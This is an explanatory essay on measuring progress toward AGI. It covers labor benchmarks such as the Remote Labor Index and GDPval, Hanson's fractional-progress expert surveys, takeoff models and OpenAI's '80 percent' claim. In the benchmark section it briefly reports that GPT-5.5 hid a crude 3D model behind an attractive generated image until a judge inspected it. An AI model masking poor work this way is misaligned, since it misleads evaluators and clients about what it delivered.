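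Foresight Institute's *AI*, written when the household robot PR2 was new, also divided intelligence into skills. According to the paper, programmers were close to being able to write any specific skill a typical person could learn, but probably no existing robot could pass the coffee test, let alone Nilsson's. Language models are awkward for Hanson's view because one training process gave them thousands of skills at once. He could answer that the skills were in the training text, which took humanity centuries to write.

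A share of tasks is an attractive measure of progress because its endpoints are fixed. A system that can do no tasks is at zero and one that can do all of them is at 100 percent, so nobody has to pick a starting model or guess what score an AGI would get. Outsiders can also apply the measure without knowing how a system works. Anyone using it still has to decide what counts as one task.

### One job, several percentages

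Suppose the manager of a small clinic has ten tasks in a 40-hour week. An AI system can do eight of them, such as booking appointments and sending invoices, and each of the eight takes two hours. The other two, training staff and calming upset patients, take twelve hours each. The system can do 80 percent of the tasks, but they take up only 40 percent of the hours. If the clinic would have to pay $20 an hour for the first eight tasks and $60 an hour for the other two, the system can do about 18 percent of the work by value.

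| Unit | Done by the system | Whole job | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| Hours | 16 | 40 | 40% |
| Wages | $320 | $1,760 | 18% |
| Wages, once the eight tasks cost $2 an hour | $32 | $1,472 | 2% |

The last row shows the system's progress after it becomes widely available and the price of the eight tasks collapses. Measured by current wages, its progress drops from 18 percent to 2 percent because its success has made those tasks less valuable. An economist can prevent this drop by using wages from an earlier year, but then the percentage describes that year's economy instead of the current one.

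Even counting tasks requires deciding where one task ends and the next begins. If the clinic's job description lists the eight small tasks as a single task, "administration", the system does one task out of three.

Weighting tasks by wages also leaves out unpaid work. The economist Arthur Pigou observed that a man who marries his housekeeper lowers the national income, because her work is no longer paid. Under wage weights, the marriage would also lower the score of a robot that can only cook, even though its abilities hadn't changed.

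The share also depends on tasks that nobody has listed yet. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, therefore compares the growth of AI's abilities with the growth of work in which people keep a comparative advantage. Suppose machines can do 90 of 100 tasks, and then 80 new tasks appear, of which machines can do 20. Machines can now do 110 tasks, but their share has fallen from 90 to 61 percent. Nilsson's general system would avoid this problem because it could learn the new jobs as people do, but we can't test for that ability with a fixed list of tasks.

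### Three benchmarks of paid work

Three well-known benchmarks test AI systems on samples of paid work, and their percentage scores are easy to mistake for the share of work AI can do.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on the platform Upwork. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, which together represent over 6,000 hours of work and are worth more than $140,000. One project is to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

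The best system scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice GPT-6 Astra's 20.8%. The best score therefore rose from 6 projects to 99 in about a year. Hinchcliffe notes that the score had been doubling roughly every three months, but 41.3% can't double twice more without exceeding 100%.

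Some of the early rise came from better testing conditions. The first systems had an hour per project, while those in July had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise their drafts. Judging the work is also difficult. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an attractive picture from an image generator to hide how crude its 3D model was, and a judge had to open the model to notice.

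Unlike in the clinic, weighting by hours would hardly change these results, because in July the models did about as well on long projects as on short ones.

GDPval, from OpenAI, covers a broader range of work. According to Brand and Burnham's *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026), OpenAI chose 44 largely computer-based occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, and a typical task takes a professional about seven hours. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score of 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties.

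Human level on this scale is 57%, because a second professional exactly as good as the first, with the same rate of ties, would win 43% of the comparisons and tie 14%. GPT-5.2 Pro already scored above that on these tasks. A score of 100% would mean that no expert ever preferred the human's work. An equally good second freelancer would also score below 100% on the RLI, but the gap matters less while most of the AI's rejected work is plainly below professional standard.

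In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to cover every kind of non-physical industry in the US occupational classification, which they divided into 55 subfields. The tasks include simulating how plastic flows into a mould and finding out why a payment system has failed. Programs grade the results against hidden reference answers. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* describes a version with 122 public tasks, of which 19 are in health and medicine, two in law and one in the social sciences. By late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 47.5%. But Sun and colleagues found that mainstream systems averaged less than 1% on the hardest tier of tasks, so the total score depends on how many tasks from each tier the sample includes.

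Scores also depend on whether unfinished tasks earn partial credit. The AGI Society cites OpenAI's figure of 59.3% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra on the first version of the exam. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* shows that this figure includes partial credit, and that Astra fully completed only 34.2% of the tasks. Employers may care more about the lower number. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models earned 65% of the available marks on the research group's own work. But even the newer models that Hong tested in November fell short of the group's standard for its employees.

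| Benchmark | Work it samples | What counts as success | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Finished freelance projects whose results judges can see or hear | At least as good as the freelancer's work | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| GDPval | Self-contained computer tasks from 44 occupations | Experts prefer it to a professional's work or call a tie | 74% (February 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Computer workflows in 55 subfields, with answers a program can check | Every requirement met | 47.5% (late 2026) |

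All three benchmarks leave out physical work, so none of their scores is a share of all human work. In 2020 Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that 37% of US jobs, which pay 46% of wages, could be done entirely from home. Even if the RLI represented all of that work perfectly, 41.3% of it would be about 15% of US jobs, or 19% of US wages.

The RLI doesn't represent all remote work either. Brand and Burnham point out that it favours design and multimedia, because judges have to be able to inspect the results. GDPval gives every occupation the same number of tasks, however many people work in it. Both benchmarks provide all the relevant information at the start, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants, ask again and remember what the company decided last month. Brand and Burnham expect that if AI systems score highly, people will delegate more of their work and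 spend more time checking it, much as programmers already do.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose tasks by share of output or by the official list of occupations. They test models only in fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design, biology and law, and leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% when they published the benchmark in November 2026. Choosing tasks this way is reasonable for someone investing in AI, but it weights work by what AI companies might earn from it, which has little to do with how general a system is.

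### A bet on ten tasks

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage use a much shorter list in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of that year. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. They agreed in December 2024 that eight would be "strong evidence" for the G in AGI.

A panel of judges will decide what is technically feasible at a modest cost. The terms define this as about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's effort per task. The winning systems may be adapted to a task, but they can't be ten completely separate systems. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

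The judges have not ruled on anything yet, so the last column of the table is an estimate of how they would rule on each task if they had to decide in December 2026.

| Task | Evidence so far | Would it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including the jokes | Some models accept video, but short clips are easier than a whole film | Probably |
| Understand a new novel | Great improvement since 2024, when the best model was far behind readers | Probably |
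| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious inventions | Fluent writing, and an agent can check its facts against sources | Probably |
| Master almost any new video game within hours | Near-perfect play on the simple games of ARC-AGI-3, much less evidence on commercial games | Unclear |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | The top score on Snorkel AI's test of legal work is 46% | Unclear |
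| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Models handle large software projects, but "bug-free" is a severe standard | Unclear |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No convincing example | No |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay | No convincing example | No |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little human help | An OpenAI model produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Anthropic's newest models solved two open problems about black holes | Arguable |
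| Turn mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Anthropic's models did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours | Almost certainly |

The last two entries draw partly on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). If AI fails at the books and the screenplay, Brundage needs it to succeed at all eight other tasks, including the discovery. But at the present pace AI could improve a lot in a year, and the games, briefs and code look well within reach.

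If the final count is six of the ten tasks, the system has completed 60 percent of the list but is 75 percent of the way to the threshold of eight. Marcus and Brundage say that ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, that two are work for experts, and that four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. If the six successes were the ordinary and expert tasks, anyone who defines AGI by a typical educated adult could say that the system had already passed 100 percent.

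The tasks also overlap. Following a film and following a novel take much the same understanding of plot and character, so one improvement could add two successes, or 20 percent of the list. How hard a task seems to people is also a poor guide to what AI will do next. Turning proofs into checkable form was one of the four elite tasks, and it is now the safest of the ten to count as a success. Marcus and Brundage didn't claim that the tasks were equal steps, and they specified what eight successes would mean without giving a value to six.

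### From a share to a distance

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, built a model that does put a value on the steps in between. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) estimates how much more computing power it takes to go from an AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to one that could do 100%. Davidson weighted the tasks by their economic value in 2020, which avoids the problem of falling wages.

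Davidson measured the distance in effective compute, which is the number of operations used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm needs half as many operations for the same result, effective compute doubles. His central guess was that, with the algorithms of 2020, full automation would take 10<sup>36</sup> operations and automating 20% of tasks would take 10<sup>32</sup>, a gap of four orders of magnitude.

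If effective compute grew tenfold every year, AI would cross that gap in four years. Davidson expected growth to speed up, because AI that can do some of the tasks attracts investment and helps with research. He gave about even odds that going from 20% to 100% would take less than three years.

Nobody can measure the size of the gap in advance, so Davidson inferred it from indirect evidence, such as how unevenly AI performs across fields and how ability varies with brain size. An AI that does 20% of tasks is close to doing all of them if the gap is one order of magnitude, but very far from it if the gap is eight.

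The tasks in between matter too. The table is a simplified calculation, not Davidson's own, for two imaginary economies with the same gap of four orders of magnitude. In the first, the remaining tasks are spread evenly between the easiest and the hardest. In the second, most of them are fairly easy and a few are extremely hard. (The distance covered in the second is the cube of the distance in the first.)

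| Share of tasks AI can do | Distance covered from 20%, tasks spread evenly | Distance covered from 20%, a few very hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 60% | 50% | 13% |
| 80% | 75% | 42% |
| 90% | 88% | 67% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Moravec's terms, the first economy is a steady slope and the second is a broad plain with a few steep mountains. The share of tasks AI can do, like the share of land under water, doesn't show which landscape is being flooded, so the difficulty of the tasks has to be measured separately. One measure is how long each task takes a person. This works fairly well for software, but on the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that longer projects were no harder for AI than short ones. In July 2026, models could finish in minutes some programming and digital art that would take a person hours, but they still couldn't transcribe a piece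 of music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

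## Expert judgements of the fraction covered

One way to estimate the fraction covered is to ask researchers who have worked on the problem for decades, who may have a sense of how much is left even if no test can measure that. Robin Hanson tried this in *AI Progress Estimate* in August 2012. He had worked in AI at Lockheed and NASA until 1993 and had just been to a conference in his old specialty, reasoning with probabilities. The most impressive demonstration there was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 27% of its sentences as true and 8% as describing an event that mattered.

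Hanson guessed that in twenty years his area had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability, without noticeably speeding up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he put the same question to about 15 experts he met at talks and workshops.

He wanted people with at least twenty years in their field, and he asked them to judge the field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. Otherwise they could draw its boundaries in hindsight around whatever had gone well. The rule also guards against the opposite error, which is to measure progress against a goal that has since expanded. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that solving part of the problem reveals how much more "human-level AI" involves, so the goal moves away almost as fast as the field advances.

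### From a fraction to a date

If a field has covered a fraction *f* of the distance and continues at the same speed, then

years left = years elapsed × (1 − *f*) / *f*

If 5% of the distance was covered in twenty years, the rest would take 20 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 380 years at the same rate. If 10% was covered, it would take 20 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 180 years. When the fraction is this small, a slight difference between estimates moves the projected date by centuries. The table applies the formula to some of the answers collected in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014).

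| Subfield | Expert and year | Covered in 20 years | Human level at a constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Past human level from the start | Before 1993 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 2192 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | 2396 |
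| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Less than 1% | After 3993 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Less than 1% | After 3994 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Less than 0.5% | After 5997 |

Experts on the same subfield sometimes disagreed widely. Henry Kautz put language at 10% in 2016, half of Cardie's figure. Using his estimate instead of hers moves the projected date from 2093 to 2196.

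AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, turned all the answers into a single forecast. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives a median of 372 years from 2020, so human-level AI would arrive in 2392. A 5% answer from 2012 gives exactly this number, since it leaves 380 years, eight of which had passed by 2020.

The forecast assumes that AI keeps advancing at its average past rate, and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. The second assumption is a theory of how AGI is composed. The table would put AGI before 1993 if a single mature subfield were enough, and around the year 6000 if all of them were needed, as cognitive synergy might suggest. Hanson himself thought the median too optimistic. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he expected half the subfields to take two to four centuries to reach human level, and a broadly capable AI to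 take longer because it would probably need most of them. AI Impacts adds that some of the necessary subfields may not exist yet, and nobody can say what fraction of those is complete.

The experts also had no instructions on what to count. A reader of Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, objected that distance in research has no unit like feet or metres. A percentage makes sense if there are many insights left to find, all about equally hard, but means much less if only a few deep principles are missing. The first case fits Hanson's view of the mind as a large collection of skills.

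### The survey of 2016

In 2016 AI Impacts put Hanson's question to a larger group, researchers in machine learning. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), they first named the research area they had worked in longest and how long they had worked in it. They then considered three points:

- A, where the area was when they started
- B, where it was now
- C, where it would need to be for software to have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area"

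They estimated what fraction of the distance from A to C had been covered at B, and said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the area.

This wording gives a starting point and an endpoint but lets each respondent choose how to measure progress between them. The starting point is the beginning of the respondent's own career, so 15% from a newcomer and 15% from a veteran mean different things until they are converted into dates. AI Impacts converted 107 of the 111 responses. It left out the few that put a subfield at or beyond human level already, which makes the median date slightly later.

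| Respondents | Median years left, from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all | 36 | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in the field (69 people) | 24 | 2044 |
| At least 10 years (38 people) | 86 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years (8 people) | 142 | 2162 |
| Answered about machine learning as a whole | 32 | 2052 |
| Answered about a narrower subfield | 44 | 2064 |

When AI Impacts asked Hanson in 2020 why the two surveys differed by a factor of ten, he pointed out that he had only asked people with twenty years' experience. Restricting the 2016 survey in the same way closes much of the gap, but doesn't explain why experience matters so much. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, so veterans were averaging it with many slow years. This is supported by the 67% of respondents who said their subfield was accelerating. Alternatively, newcomers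 may overrate the progress they have seen.

Acceleration probably can't explain the whole difference. The veterans' answers implied 146 years to go from 2016, so the previous twenty years of progress equalled 20/146, or 14%, of the remaining distance. The newcomers' answers implied 28 years to go. If they had typically spent five years in the field, the progress they had seen equalled 5/28, or 18%, of the remaining distance. If both groups were describing the same field, it would have progressed more in the last five years than in the last twenty, which is impossible because the twenty include the five. So the groups must have judged the same progress differently or been looking at different fields. It's quite likely that they were looking at different fields, because young researchers tend to join fast-moving ones and eight veterans are too few to represent all of AI.

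The choice of subfields also affects comparisons between the surveys. Hanson's list included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody named in 2016. A survey of machine-learning researchers will also miss any field outside machine learning that AGI turns out to need. The 2016 answers are not fully consistent with each other either, since they put machine learning as a whole 12 years ahead of its narrower subfields, though it can hardly reach human level before its parts do.

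The fractions matched one of the survey's direct forecasts of when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave even odds of this within 40 years, or 36 years from 2020, exactly as the fractions implied. But respondents asked for the chance of it happening within 40 years said 30%, and those asked when machines could do every occupation said 90 years. These answers were so far apart that the fractions had a good chance of matching one of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known biases of expert surveys, along with the possible overrepresentation of researchers who are optimistic about their field.

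Nobody seems to have published a newer extrapolation from fractions. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of that year's questions were identical to the earlier ones. Attention went to the direct forecasts. In 2023 the median date for a 50% chance of machines that beat people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median date for a 50% chance of full automation of all occupations was 2116.

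### The trouble with a constant speed

Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* counts Hanson's method among forecasts that extrapolate from past capabilities, and contrasts these with reasoning from first principles, such as how much computation the brain uses. Here the two approaches conflict. In the decades before Hanson's survey, the price of computing fell about tenfold every eight years. If AI's past speed depended on that decline, maintaining it for 372 years would require the price to fall by a factor of about 10<sup>48</sup>. At that rate, training runs that started from the computation used for GPT-3 would pass Cotra's estimate of the computation done by the whole of evolution after roughly 135 years, with more than two centuries of the 372 years remaining.

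Evolution produced human intelligence without any ideas, which counts against the objection that extra computing power wouldn't help because researchers lack the right ideas. It is more plausible that the experts' fractions grow like an investment with compound interest, so that the last 90 percent takes much less than nine times as long as the first 10.

The survey soon showed signs of this. A few weeks after Hanson's post, AlexNet set off the deep-learning boom. None of the experts he asked in 2012 had noticed any acceleration. Between 2014 and 2016, four experts reported it, and three of them placed it in the last few years. The median fraction did not reflect the change, because an expert who had seen eighteen slow years and two fast ones still answered 5%.

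### The subfields in 2026

If progress had been constant since 1993, the year Cardie counted from, natural language processing would have been 33% of the way to human level by 2026. Language models now translate, summarise and answer questions about a text roughly as well as educated people, which covers most of what the field was working on in 2013. The 33% figure is much too low, even with a generous allowance for the models' confident mistakes.

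Mitchell's figure for analogical reasoning would have grown from 5% to 8.5%. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy problem. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then changed the problems, for example by scrambling the alphabet, and the models' results fell much more than people's. That was a good reason to doubt the first finding, but later models have solved most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which also depend on analogy.

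Hall's estimate for computer-assisted training, which would still be below 2%, also looks far too low. Greg Kestin and colleagues reported in 2025 that Harvard physics students learned about twice as much from an AI tutor as in a well-taught class, and in less time. The trial covered only two lessons in one course, so it doesn't show that machines can generally teach as well as people.

Robotics has progressed less. Dollar's estimate for grasping would be under 1.6%, and a reader of Hanson's blog already thought 1% implausibly low. Figure's household humanoids have clearly come further than that, though a human hand is still far more capable. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said robotics was two to three years from its equivalent of the ChatGPT launch, according to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*.

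Husfeldt's estimate for explanations may have held up best. Models explain school physics clearly, but when they explain how they reached their own answers, they often leave out what influenced them. The field is either near human level or has barely started, depending on which kind of explanation he meant.

On this evidence, the median subfield in Hanson's list has come close to human level within about 14 years, while the method's estimate was 380. The 2016 newcomers' forecast of 2044 was the closest, and even that now looks late for most subfields outside robotics. This counts against the idea that the newcomers had simply overrated recent progress. It doesn't show that they had better judgement than the veterans, because any optimistic forecast would look better after the field sped up.

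The experts of 2012 may have been right about the 5% and wrong only about what would follow. To get from 5% to 100% in 14 years, the fraction covered would have to double about every 3.2 years. If it had already been doing that before 2012, half of the 5% would have come in about the last three years, and the experts would have noticed, but they reported no acceleration. So either progress sped up abruptly after they answered, or much more than 5% of the work was already done in 2012 and no one could see it.

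### Milestones from the same survey

The 2016 survey offers a firmer check because respondents also made forecasts about 32 specific tasks. One group gave the year by which each task had an even chance of being feasible, and another gave the chance that it would be feasible within ten years, or by 2026.

| Task | Even odds by | Chance by 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | 5% | In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, on which the best human scored 90 |
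| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which to prove | 2066 | 5% | AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026, though people chose many of them |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 2023 | 25% | Reached around 2023 |
| Write simple, readable Python programs such as a sorting routine | 2026 | 50% | Reached by about 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2022 | 55% | No public demonstration |
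| Write a best-selling novel or story | 2046 | 1% | No known case |

The researchers' forecasts were decades too late for mathematics and too early for laundry. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an earlier scoring in Asterisk, found that the experts had placed six milestones too early and six too late, usually by a little. They looked well calibrated at the time, but the mathematics milestones had not yet arrived. Errors in both directions are a problem for extrapolating from the median subfield, because they suggest that specialists can't tell which subfields are about to advance.

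Direct forecasts, like the fractions, have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

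Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He attributes some of his other misses to reading benchmark scores on the wrong scale, since a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. People who estimate what fraction of the way to AGI has been covered could easily make the same mistake. His scoring covers a short period and leans towards benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, where AI did especially well. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or economic output.

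### OpenAI's 80 percent

Company leaders did well in Todd's comparison. They were only a little too optimistic, and what they predicted would take six months took about six to eighteen. That record is a reason to take seriously the 80% that OpenAI's Mark Chen gave, even though he stood to benefit from a high number.

The 80% figure comes from Heath's (2026) interviews with OpenAI's leaders in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, which TIME published on 26 August. Other outlets then repeated it during the excitement over GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, published on 6 September by the Chinese business and technology site 钛媒体, reports that Chen estimated the company had come 80% of the way. It also reports Altman as saying that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

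Chen's remark didn't specify a test, a starting point or a unit. 钛媒体 cites the definition in OpenAI's charter but doesn't report that Chen was using it. Altman's comments suggest a narrower endpoint. If he expected AGI within months but a breakthrough in robotics only after two or three years, what he means by AGI doesn't require a body. A week after the interviews appeared, Greg Brockman was asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. According to Siegler, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which makes the endpoint vaguer still.

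Under Hanson's formula, the time remaining depends on when the project began as well as on the fraction completed. At a constant speed, a project that is 80% complete needs another quarter of the time it has already taken.

| Starting point | Time elapsed by August 2026 | Time left | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Dartmouth workshop that founded AI, 1956 | 70 years | 17.5 years | Early 2044 |
| OpenAI's founding, December 2015 | 10.7 years | 2.7 years | Spring 2029 |
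| The release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | 3.8 years | 11 months | Summer 2027 |

None of these dates agrees with Altman's. At a steady rate, if the remaining 20% took only the last four months of 2026, the first 80% would have taken 16 months, and progress toward AGI would have begun in April 2025. OpenAI's leaders surely didn't mean that. They may have expected the last part to go much faster than the rest, or Chen and Altman may have had different endpoints in mind.

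钛媒体 objects that nobody outside OpenAI can check the denominator, and that claims of being close to AGI help a company raise money while it prepares to go public. It proposes concluding that the 80% was marketing if, by the end of 2026, OpenAI can't point to an internal system that clearly beats people on a broad, independently chosen sample of economically valuable tasks. That would be a fair test of Altman's prediction, but it is too hard on Chen, because a company could really be 80% of the way to AGI and stay there for years.
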